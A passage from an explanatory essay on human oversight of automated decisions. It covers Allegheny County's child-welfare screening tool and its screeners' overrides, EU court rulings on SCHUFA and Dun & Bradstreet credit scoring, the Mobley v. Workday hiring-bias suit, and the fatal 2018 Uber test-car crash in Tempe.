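| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

With workers in charge, the gap was less than half of what it would have been under the main hypothetical policy. The two aren't directly comparable, because that policy would also have investigated more children, about 59% of the Black and white children in the data compared with the workers' 47%. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it matched the workers' overall rate in the original data, but it no longer does in the corrected data. However, the stricter policy would have investigated only 27% of children and still produced a larger gap than the workers did, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the cut-off.

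The table also shows that workers' decisions were almost exactly as unequal with the tool as without it. Workers prevented the software from making the system less equal, but they did not make it fairer than it had been before.

In the original analysis, the tool alone looked more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the workers 50.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. Accuracy is also hard to define here. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. If workers left alone a family that the tool would have selected for investigation, nobody can know what an investigation would have found.

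### Why workers departed from the score

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. The workers looked at each report as a whole, including details the tool didn't have. In Carla's case, the teacher may mention that the boy's clothes were clean until the family's washing machine broke, or that his grandmother has started bringing him lunch. According to the county's 2024 review, Kawakami and others found that screeners used such details to work out what had caused what, then decided whether the score fitted that explanation.

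Workers also read the same records differently from the model. GroupLens (2022), in a blog post about the racial-disparity study, quotes one worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This worker had looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. A model trained on thousands of families may treat the same prison term as a sign of risk. Most of the workers said they hadn't set out to reduce racial gaps, and that the reduction was a side effect of looking at each family's circumstances.

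*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they rarely changed their decision to match it, and they said that the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to history and to particular risk factors. Wildeman calls these explanations rationalisations. This is a useful caution, because a worker who has already decided can always find something that the software left out.

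Some disagreements arose because screeners and the tool assess different things. A screener wants to know whether Carla's son is safe this week, while the tool estimates what a court will do over two years, so both could be right about the same child. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's targets to scoring a player by the rules of a different game.

Screeners had to judge the score without knowing which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out, but sometimes reached the wrong conclusion. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of opposing it, since supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory label. But screeners could compare the score with the details they heard on the phone call, which may be why they disagreed with it more often than the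 Polish counsellors, who faced a similar documentation requirement.

### The case against leaving it to the workers

Before 2016, screeners could check all the same records, but the county had no way to tell whether they did. According to its review, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk families and did not investigate one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county measured risk using the tool's own scores, so this evidence is partly circular. Still, it seems unlikely that the calls about so many low-scoring families all justified a visit.

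Workers' judgement can also be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 9 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which added to the racial disparity.

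Rittenhouse and colleagues compared nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the county began using the tool. They found that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by about 3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. An earlier draft, which the county cited in 2024, had put the reduction in the removal gap at 73%. The estimates assume that rates for Black and white families would have moved in parallel without the tool. Two of the three authors were on the team that built the tool, so independent confirmation is desirable, though the article passed peer review and its method is open to inspection.

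Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. The county's summary of a Stanford study, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but doesn't mark the change as statistically significant. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, found that access to the score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities in the tool's first 17 months.

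This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that the tool was more unequal than the workers, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the same office before it had one. A score can make workers more consistent even if it would be a poor substitute for them. After 2016, screeners differed less from one another in how they treated Black and white families.

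The racial gap narrowed most among the families with the highest scores, for whom the county had made investigation the default and discretion harder to use. In the early data, investigations of these families rose for both races, and slightly more for white children. Some of the greater equality therefore came from investigating more white families, which is an improvement only if those children needed it.

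Neither side of this argument supports removing the supervisor or giving her unlimited discretion. Knowing which overrides turn out well would help. Before the tool, screeners never learned what happened to the families they had referred for investigation or screened out, so they had little chance to improve. The county now plans to give them feedback on their overrides.

### What Carla can find out

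Suppose that Carla's score is 18 because the county's records still list her former partner, who has been to jail, as living with her. He moved out four years ago, but the screener can't tell this from the database, and the teacher has never met him. The supervisor accepts the default, and an investigator visits Carla's home.

Carla could have corrected the mistake in one sentence, but the county's description of the screening stage doesn't include a conversation with the parent. It says staff check the report with the caller and against official records. All the good overrides in the research therefore came from what other people had said or written about the family.

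It is unclear whether Carla could ever find out about the score of 18. The county's web page and its 2024 review both explain the tool, but neither mentions any way for parents to see a score, correct the records behind it or appeal against the decision to investigate. A general law on public records might still provide such a right. The investigator can't tell Carla the score because he hasn't seen it, and the screener saw only the high-risk label.

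An appeal might not be much use against the visit itself, because the investigation would be nearly over if a reviewer took six weeks. There is also a good reason not to warn parents before a visit, since a parent who is hurting a child could use the time to hide it. Neither point applies once the investigation has ended, and correcting the file would still be useful to Carla then. The tool uses data from past reports, so this report may affect her score the next time somebody calls, and so may the record of a man who no longer lives there.

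If the county later asks a court to remove her children, a judge will have to decide whether they can stay at home. That is an important protection, but it comes late and concerns a different question from screening. Many families will go through an investigation without reaching a court.

Judging by its published material, the county has been much more open with researchers than with individual parents. It commissioned an ethical review and several evaluations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise it for disclosing the fault in the scores. They don't say whether anyone told the families who had been wrongly labelled. Those families had no obvious way to find out whether they had benefited from a conscientious supervisor or were among the 57%.

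Agencies can also use the worker's role as an argument against outside scrutiny. New York City's child-protection agency uses a set of six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a highly critical article. The agency says public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only choose cases for employees to review and don't make final decisions. This is a poor argument even if the employees do their job well, because the algorithms still affect which families are reviewed, and parents who don't know about a review can't judge its quality.

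### What parents asked for

Logan Stapleton and others held discussion groups about such tools for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). Most of the participants were caseworkers or parents who had been through the system. According to the county's review, the 35 participants had largely negative views of the tools. They thought the tools extended surveillance and made the agency more of a threat than a source of help. They objected to the use of demographic data and postcodes, expected the tools to repeat existing racism, and wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the tools. Some said the money would do more good if the county gave it to families.

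The county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. This is a fair answer to the claim about racism, at least if the findings of Rittenhouse and colleagues hold up. It doesn't answer the other concerns, because a tool that treats racial groups equally could still send an investigator to a mother who needed a washing machine.

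The study recruited 13 of its participants through an organisation for affected parents, who may be more critical than most. By contrast, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) mentions earlier research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of affected communities in which people's sense of justice depended partly on how far they trusted the child-welfare system in general, which a better score wouldn't change, and partly on whether and how agencies shared risk information with families.

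In its 2024 review, the county said it planned to train new screeners in how the tool works, give them feedback on their overrides, present the scores more clearly and study the effects on children's safety. It also promised to keep the public informed about its algorithms. It did not list plans to tell parents their scores or let them correct the records.

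## Credit scores and job screening supplied by outside companies

Allegheny County runs its screening tool and also decides which families to visit, so a parent like Carla at least knows which office to complain to. Lenders and employers often get their scores from another company. If a score is wrong, the lender can say, perhaps truthfully, that it only followed the score, and the supplier can say that it never refused anybody a loan. A customer who complains to the lender reaches people who don't know how her score was calculated, while the supplier's staff can't lend her money.

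A supplier's error also affects the customer at each lender that uses its score. Suppose ten lenders each have a 30% chance of wrongly refusing her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse her is about six in a million. If they all follow the same score, it is 30%.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has dealt with this split in responsibility twice, in cases about a loan and a phone contract. A federal court in California is dealing with a similar problem in hiring.

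### The loan that SCHUFA didn't refuse

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay. To calculate a score, it places each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete some entries she said were wrong.

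According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, lost, and took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The CJEU answered in December 2023, more than five years after OQ's complaint.

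On a narrow reading of "decision", SCHUFA only does preparatory work and the lender decides. This is reasonable because lenders choose their own cut-offs. If one bank requires a score of 90 and another requires 95, a customer with a score of 93 gets a loan from the first but not the second, even though SCHUFA gave both banks the same score. On a wider reading, a score that settles the outcome in practice is already a decision, even if the lender formally accepts or rejects the customer.

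The CJEU chose the wider reading of "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but according to its preamble it may include a "measure", and the judges thought this broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. Article 22 also requires a significant effect, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA makes a solely automated decision when it produces a score that the lender "draws strongly" on.

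The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. The right to information about an automated decision, which the Uber drivers relied on, applies only to the company that makes the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

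The ruling could make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful, which is a larger consequence than having to explain itself. Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions, such as a law that authorises the decision. The Wiesbaden court thought only one German statute could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and it had serious doubts about that statute, which regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the statute qualifies.

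The ruling may let Ruth rely on Article 22 even if her bank's loan officer genuinely checks her file, which would otherwise rule the article out. If the supplier calculates her score and sends it to the bank, and the bank nearly always follows it, the supplier has apparently made a solely automated decision before the officer opens the file. The ruling applies less clearly if the bank runs the software itself, because the CJEU was considering a score that one company passes to another.

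### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU gave no test for when a lender draws strongly on a score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the lender's decision to refuse OQ.

Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another looks at their payslips and refuses 70. The first bank clearly seems to draw strongly on the score, but the second is harder to classify. The same score could therefore count as a decision by SCHUFA when it goes to the first bank but only as information when it goes to the second, and customers can't tell which kind of bank they have applied to.

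A refusal rate of 97% doesn't prove that a bank relies on the score, because its officers might have refused 95 of the same 100 applicants without seeing any scores. To measure reliance, the bank could compare how officers assess similar applications with and without the score. A court is more likely to look at the bank's instructions. If the bank's software blocks every applicant below 50, or an officer needs a manager's signature to approve one, it would be hard to argue that the score is just one consideration among many.

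### An explanation of a €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that it didn't have to reveal anything more because of a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

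That judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. CK still didn't know why she couldn't have the phone contract, so she sued again.

The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information suggested that she had very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. A customer who receives a favourable explanation of the wrong score finds nothing in it to object to.

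An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU, which had paused the case until it decided SCHUFA's, ruled in February 2025 that a customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result, because otherwise she can't sensibly contest it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough alone. If the score that CK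 received differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain the difference.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The CJEU also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access when this would reveal a trade secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled similarly in 2023, when it ordered partial disclosure in cases involving Uber and Ola.

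The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* that the ruling doesn't settle where the boundary between transparency and secrecy lies. Authorities and courts will have to draw it case by case. This is fairer than letting the company decide, but it could be slow, and few people will go to court over a contract worth €120 a year.

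### What Ruth could use

Suppose the supplier of Ruth's credit score deducts two points for every €1,000 of debt and still counts the €6,000 she repaid last year. The error lowers her score by 12 points, from 55 to 43, which puts her below the bank's cut-off of 50. The table shows four explanations the supplier might give her.

| What the supplier tells Ruth | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| It used a recognised statistical method and weighted her data equally | Nothing, because she doesn't know which data it used |
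| A formula with 40 variables | Very little, unless she knows a statistician |
| She would have passed if she earned €500 a month more | Look for a better-paid job |
| It counted a debt of €6,000, and without that debt she would have scored 55 | Send proof of repayment and ask for a new score |

The first two explanations would not satisfy the CJEU, and the fourth would let Ruth contest the error. The third, about her income, is more troublesome because it is true but would not show her the mistake. It tells her how far different data would have changed the result, which the judges suggested a court could find sufficient. One participant in the study by Binns and colleagues thought a similar explanation was fair, but might have felt differently if a debt that no longer existed had caused the refusal.

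Ruth can partly protect herself by also asking for a copy of her data. The CJEU pointed out that the GDPR provides a separate right to this copy so that people can check whether their data are correct. If she asks only for an explanation, she depends on the supplier to mention the entry that is wrong.

Even after the supplier corrects her score, Ruth has no loan. The supplier can change the number, but only the bank can reopen her application. Neither CJEU ruling dealt with what a lender must do when it learns that it refused someone because of a wrong score. The CJEU only interpreted the law and returned both cases to the national courts, so its rulings did not themselves correct OQ's record or get CK her phone contract. (SCHUFA said during the proceedings that it had already deleted the disputed score.)

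### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a finance degree, lost his IT job in about 2017. He has said he had anxiety and depression while he looked for work. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a Californian supplier, and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which convinced him that no person had read his application, though he said he was "smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire".

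The time of the email is a reasonable ground for suspicion but weak evidence. A recruiter may have rejected him on Friday afternoon and left the software to send the messages overnight. The employer may also have used a simple rule, without AI, that rejected everyone who lacked a certain licence. Even if an AI system did reject him, the time doesn't show that his race, age or disability had anything to do with it. The employer's records might show who or what changed his application's status, but applicants don't have them.

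Many applicants never suspect anything. Experts think this may be why there have been few lawsuits about AI in hiring, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. For example, a tool that marked people down for a year's gap in employment would reject more people who had been seriously ill, even if it had no data on diagnoses. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, makes an allegation of this kind.

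### Workday as the employers' agent

American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs Mobley wanted. His lawyers therefore argue that it acted as the employers' agent, because its tools helped recommend or reject candidates. If a recruitment firm sorted applications by hand for an employer and threw away every one from someone over 40, few people would excuse the firm just because the employer chose from the rest. In July 2024 Lin found the argument plausible enough to let the case continue.

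Workday gives much the same answer as SCHUFA did. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of a process designed "with human oversight at [its] core". Workday also says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits like race or age. This is a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it is less convincing against a claim of disparate impact, because what the tool treats as a qualification may be more common in one group than another.

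Ben Green warns that a human overseer can shield a flawed algorithm from scrutiny. His warning applies to Workday too, but the overseers are recruiters at hundreds of other companies, whom Workday neither employs nor supervises.

Lin has not accepted that the recruiters' involvement is enough to end the case. In May 2025 she reasoned that a low score from Workday might count as a recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. She also thought that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The CJEU, by contrast, made the outcome depend on how strongly lenders follow the score. The weight must still matter at some point in Mobley's case,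 because a biased score can't keep anyone from getting a job if every recruiter ignores it.

In June 2026 Lin went further under California's own discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she disagreed because California's Supreme Court had held in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. A supplier could therefore be liable even if the employer was not. She also allowed applicants from other states to rely on California law, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state.

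None of these rulings is a finding that Workday discriminated against anyone. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company asking a judge to dismiss a claim argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge who refuses is saying that the alleged conduct, if proved, could be unlawful, and Lin has not decided whether Mobley's allegations are true.

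### Can the applicants sue together?

In late 2026 the dispute was about whether applicants could sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin had given preliminary permission for a group action on age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. To join, applicants had to have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI tools. Lin accepted that their qualifications differed but described their common injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

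In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they argued the case was too expensive and complex for people to bring alone. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the plaintiffs' statistics, which allege a gap in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

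A standard deviation here measures the gap that chance alone would typically produce, so a gap of 18 standard deviations practically rules out chance. But the figure doesn't show how big the gap is. If employers rejected 81% of a million Black applicants and 80% of a million others, the one-percentage-point difference would be about 18 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the same difference would be just over half a standard deviation. The figure also doesn't show whether software or recruiters caused the gap, or whether the applicants had similar qualifications.

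On 10 November 2026, Workday replied that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings on the blog Bot Mutiny. The case concerns three features: one compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, the same fault may not have followed applicants from one employer to the next, the way a wrong credit score would.

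Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI tools scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. The objection is serious because many employers use Workday's software without the AI features. Applicants can hardly answer it from their own knowledge, since employers don't normally mention in a rejection email which features they had switched on.

In their declarations, the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday presents this as a sign that the features made no difference. But most applications fail everywhere, so we would expect rejections from both kinds of employer even if the tools were biased. It would be more informative to compare the gap in success rates between Black and white applicants at the two kinds of employer, or at the same employer before and after it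 enabled a feature. If the gap grew from one percentage point to four after an employer enabled a feature, and the applicants and jobs were otherwise similar, the tool would be a likely cause.

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data he received contained no ages. Workday's own tests might help, and the company says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But in June 2026 a judge ruled that it didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because they are covered by attorney-client privilege, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Companies might test less candidly if they expected to give the results to their opponents, but outsiders can't tell from Workday's description what its tests found.

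Judge Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, Workday wants her to dismiss the 15,000 people's claims but leave each of them free to sue alone, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Anyone who sues alone may never learn whether software rejected them. In two recent hiring cases involving allegations about AI, the courts never decided whether the employer had used it (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, 2026).

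## Drivers who must supervise a partly automated car

The driver of a partly automated car is both its user and its supervisor. She can override it at any moment by turning the wheel or pressing the brake, without anyone's approval, but she may have only two or three seconds to do so. A pedestrian's safety may depend on her reaction, and a fatal crash cannot be reversed the way a credit agency can correct a wrong score or a bank can reopen a loan application.

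Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and this section covers the middle levels. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road in certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when it alerts her. At Level 4, the car can drive without her in those conditions.

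A company can design a car for Level 4 and still need a driver to supervise it constantly, as at Level 2, during software testing. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as Level 3. But Uber required its operator to monitor the road for the whole trip, with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, rather than wait for an alert as a Level 3 driver may.

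### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental software approached at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was alone in it, in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and does not decide who is legally at fault.

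| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
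| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

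Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually.

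The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance, on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car travelling at 44 mph to cover about 520 metres. Records from a streaming service show that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such activity.

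Her lawyers later said instead that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging app on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. If her lawyers are right, she deserves less of the blame, because a company that sends messages to its operators while they drive shares responsibility for the distraction.

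### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own system for warning drivers and braking automatically for pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, the car also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down significantly.

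Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems before testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash. They could presumably have done so earlier.

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make the recording simpler and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second employee was not there mainly to look out for pedestrians, but having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder for a driver to watch television.

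Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever checked Vasquez's. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had been rewarded for her performance. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The checks were too infrequent to show how common phone use was, but these cases gave Uber reason to look for it.

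### How long it takes to take over

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The lower figure accounts for the bend the car was leaving when its sensors first detected her, because drivers in a bend don't usually look outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about two seconds to stop, so the driver had about two seconds after leaving the bend to see her and start braking fully.

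Vasquez had one second left when she looked up. She started steering about a second later and braked after about 1.7 seconds. Earlier in the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after the software alerted her that it was disengaging.

If she had needed three seconds again, an alert when the radar first detected Herzberg would have left her 2.6 seconds to brake, which was enough to stop. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond but in time for the automatic brakes. This is only a rough illustration, because two reactions by one person can't establish a normal takeover time, and the first alert wasn't urgent, so she may have responded to it more slowly.

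A driver who is watching the road doesn't need an alert, but it is hard to keep watching for hours. The NTSB says "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. It cites research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators which shows that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. It can keep a driver from seeing evidence that the system is wrong, whereas in automation bias she sees the evidence and follows the system anyway.

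Suppose a woman drives 40 miles each working day in a Level 2 car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. She has to step in about twice a week and misses only 1% of the mistakes, or one every 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then makes the software a hundred times better, so that it makes one mistake every 10,000 miles, or about one a year. Because she has stopped expecting mistakes, she now misses half of them. She therefore misses one every 20,000 miles, so a hundredfold improvement in the software has only halved the danger.

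The miss rates in this example are invented. The research the NTSB cites dates from 1982 to 2010, and much of it involves professionals monitoring instruments, so it can't supply a miss rate for an ordinary driver in a new car. But the NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. Uber restored the second employee in its test cars and added live monitoring of the operator's attention. A private driver has no second employee, so she depends more on the monitoring.

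Sometimes the override causes the harm. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, a driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the car's Autopilot, and crashed into a family's home. The crash killed a 76-year-old woman.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). The criminal case ended very differently for the company and its employee.

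The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County prosecutor. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

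Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

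The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of a complex system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails. She uses the term for cases where people hold an operator responsible even though the operator had only limited control over the system, which protects the technology and those behind it.

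Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, but her fullest early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators switched off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but a valve had jammed open and the cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. Managers had also ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

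The plant operators were paying attention but had misleading information, whereas Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view of the road. She didn't need to rely on instruments to see the woman with the bicycle. Ruth's loan officer, who has forty seconds and can't see the debts behind a score, is a better example of someone with too little control to deserve the blame.

There are other good reasons to hold Vasquez responsible. Uber had trained her for about three weeks, told her not to use a phone and paid her to prevent this kind of accident. She chose to start a television programme just before driving onto a public road, which is different from the drift in attention that anyone can experience on a familiar road. Pedestrians had not agreed to take part in the test, and they depended on the operator. The rule against phones would not protect them if operators could blame complacency for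 anything they did with a phone.

Uber could have predicted the lapse even if Vasquez could have avoided it. An employer that asks hundreds of people to watch a mostly reliable machine at night should expect some of them to stop watching. The NTSB described her longest glance as deliberate distraction but also called her prolonged inattention "a typical effect of automation complacency", and these descriptions can both be true. A well-run test programme would have had a second employee, regular video checks and automatic brakes, so that one person's misconduct was less likely to kill someone.

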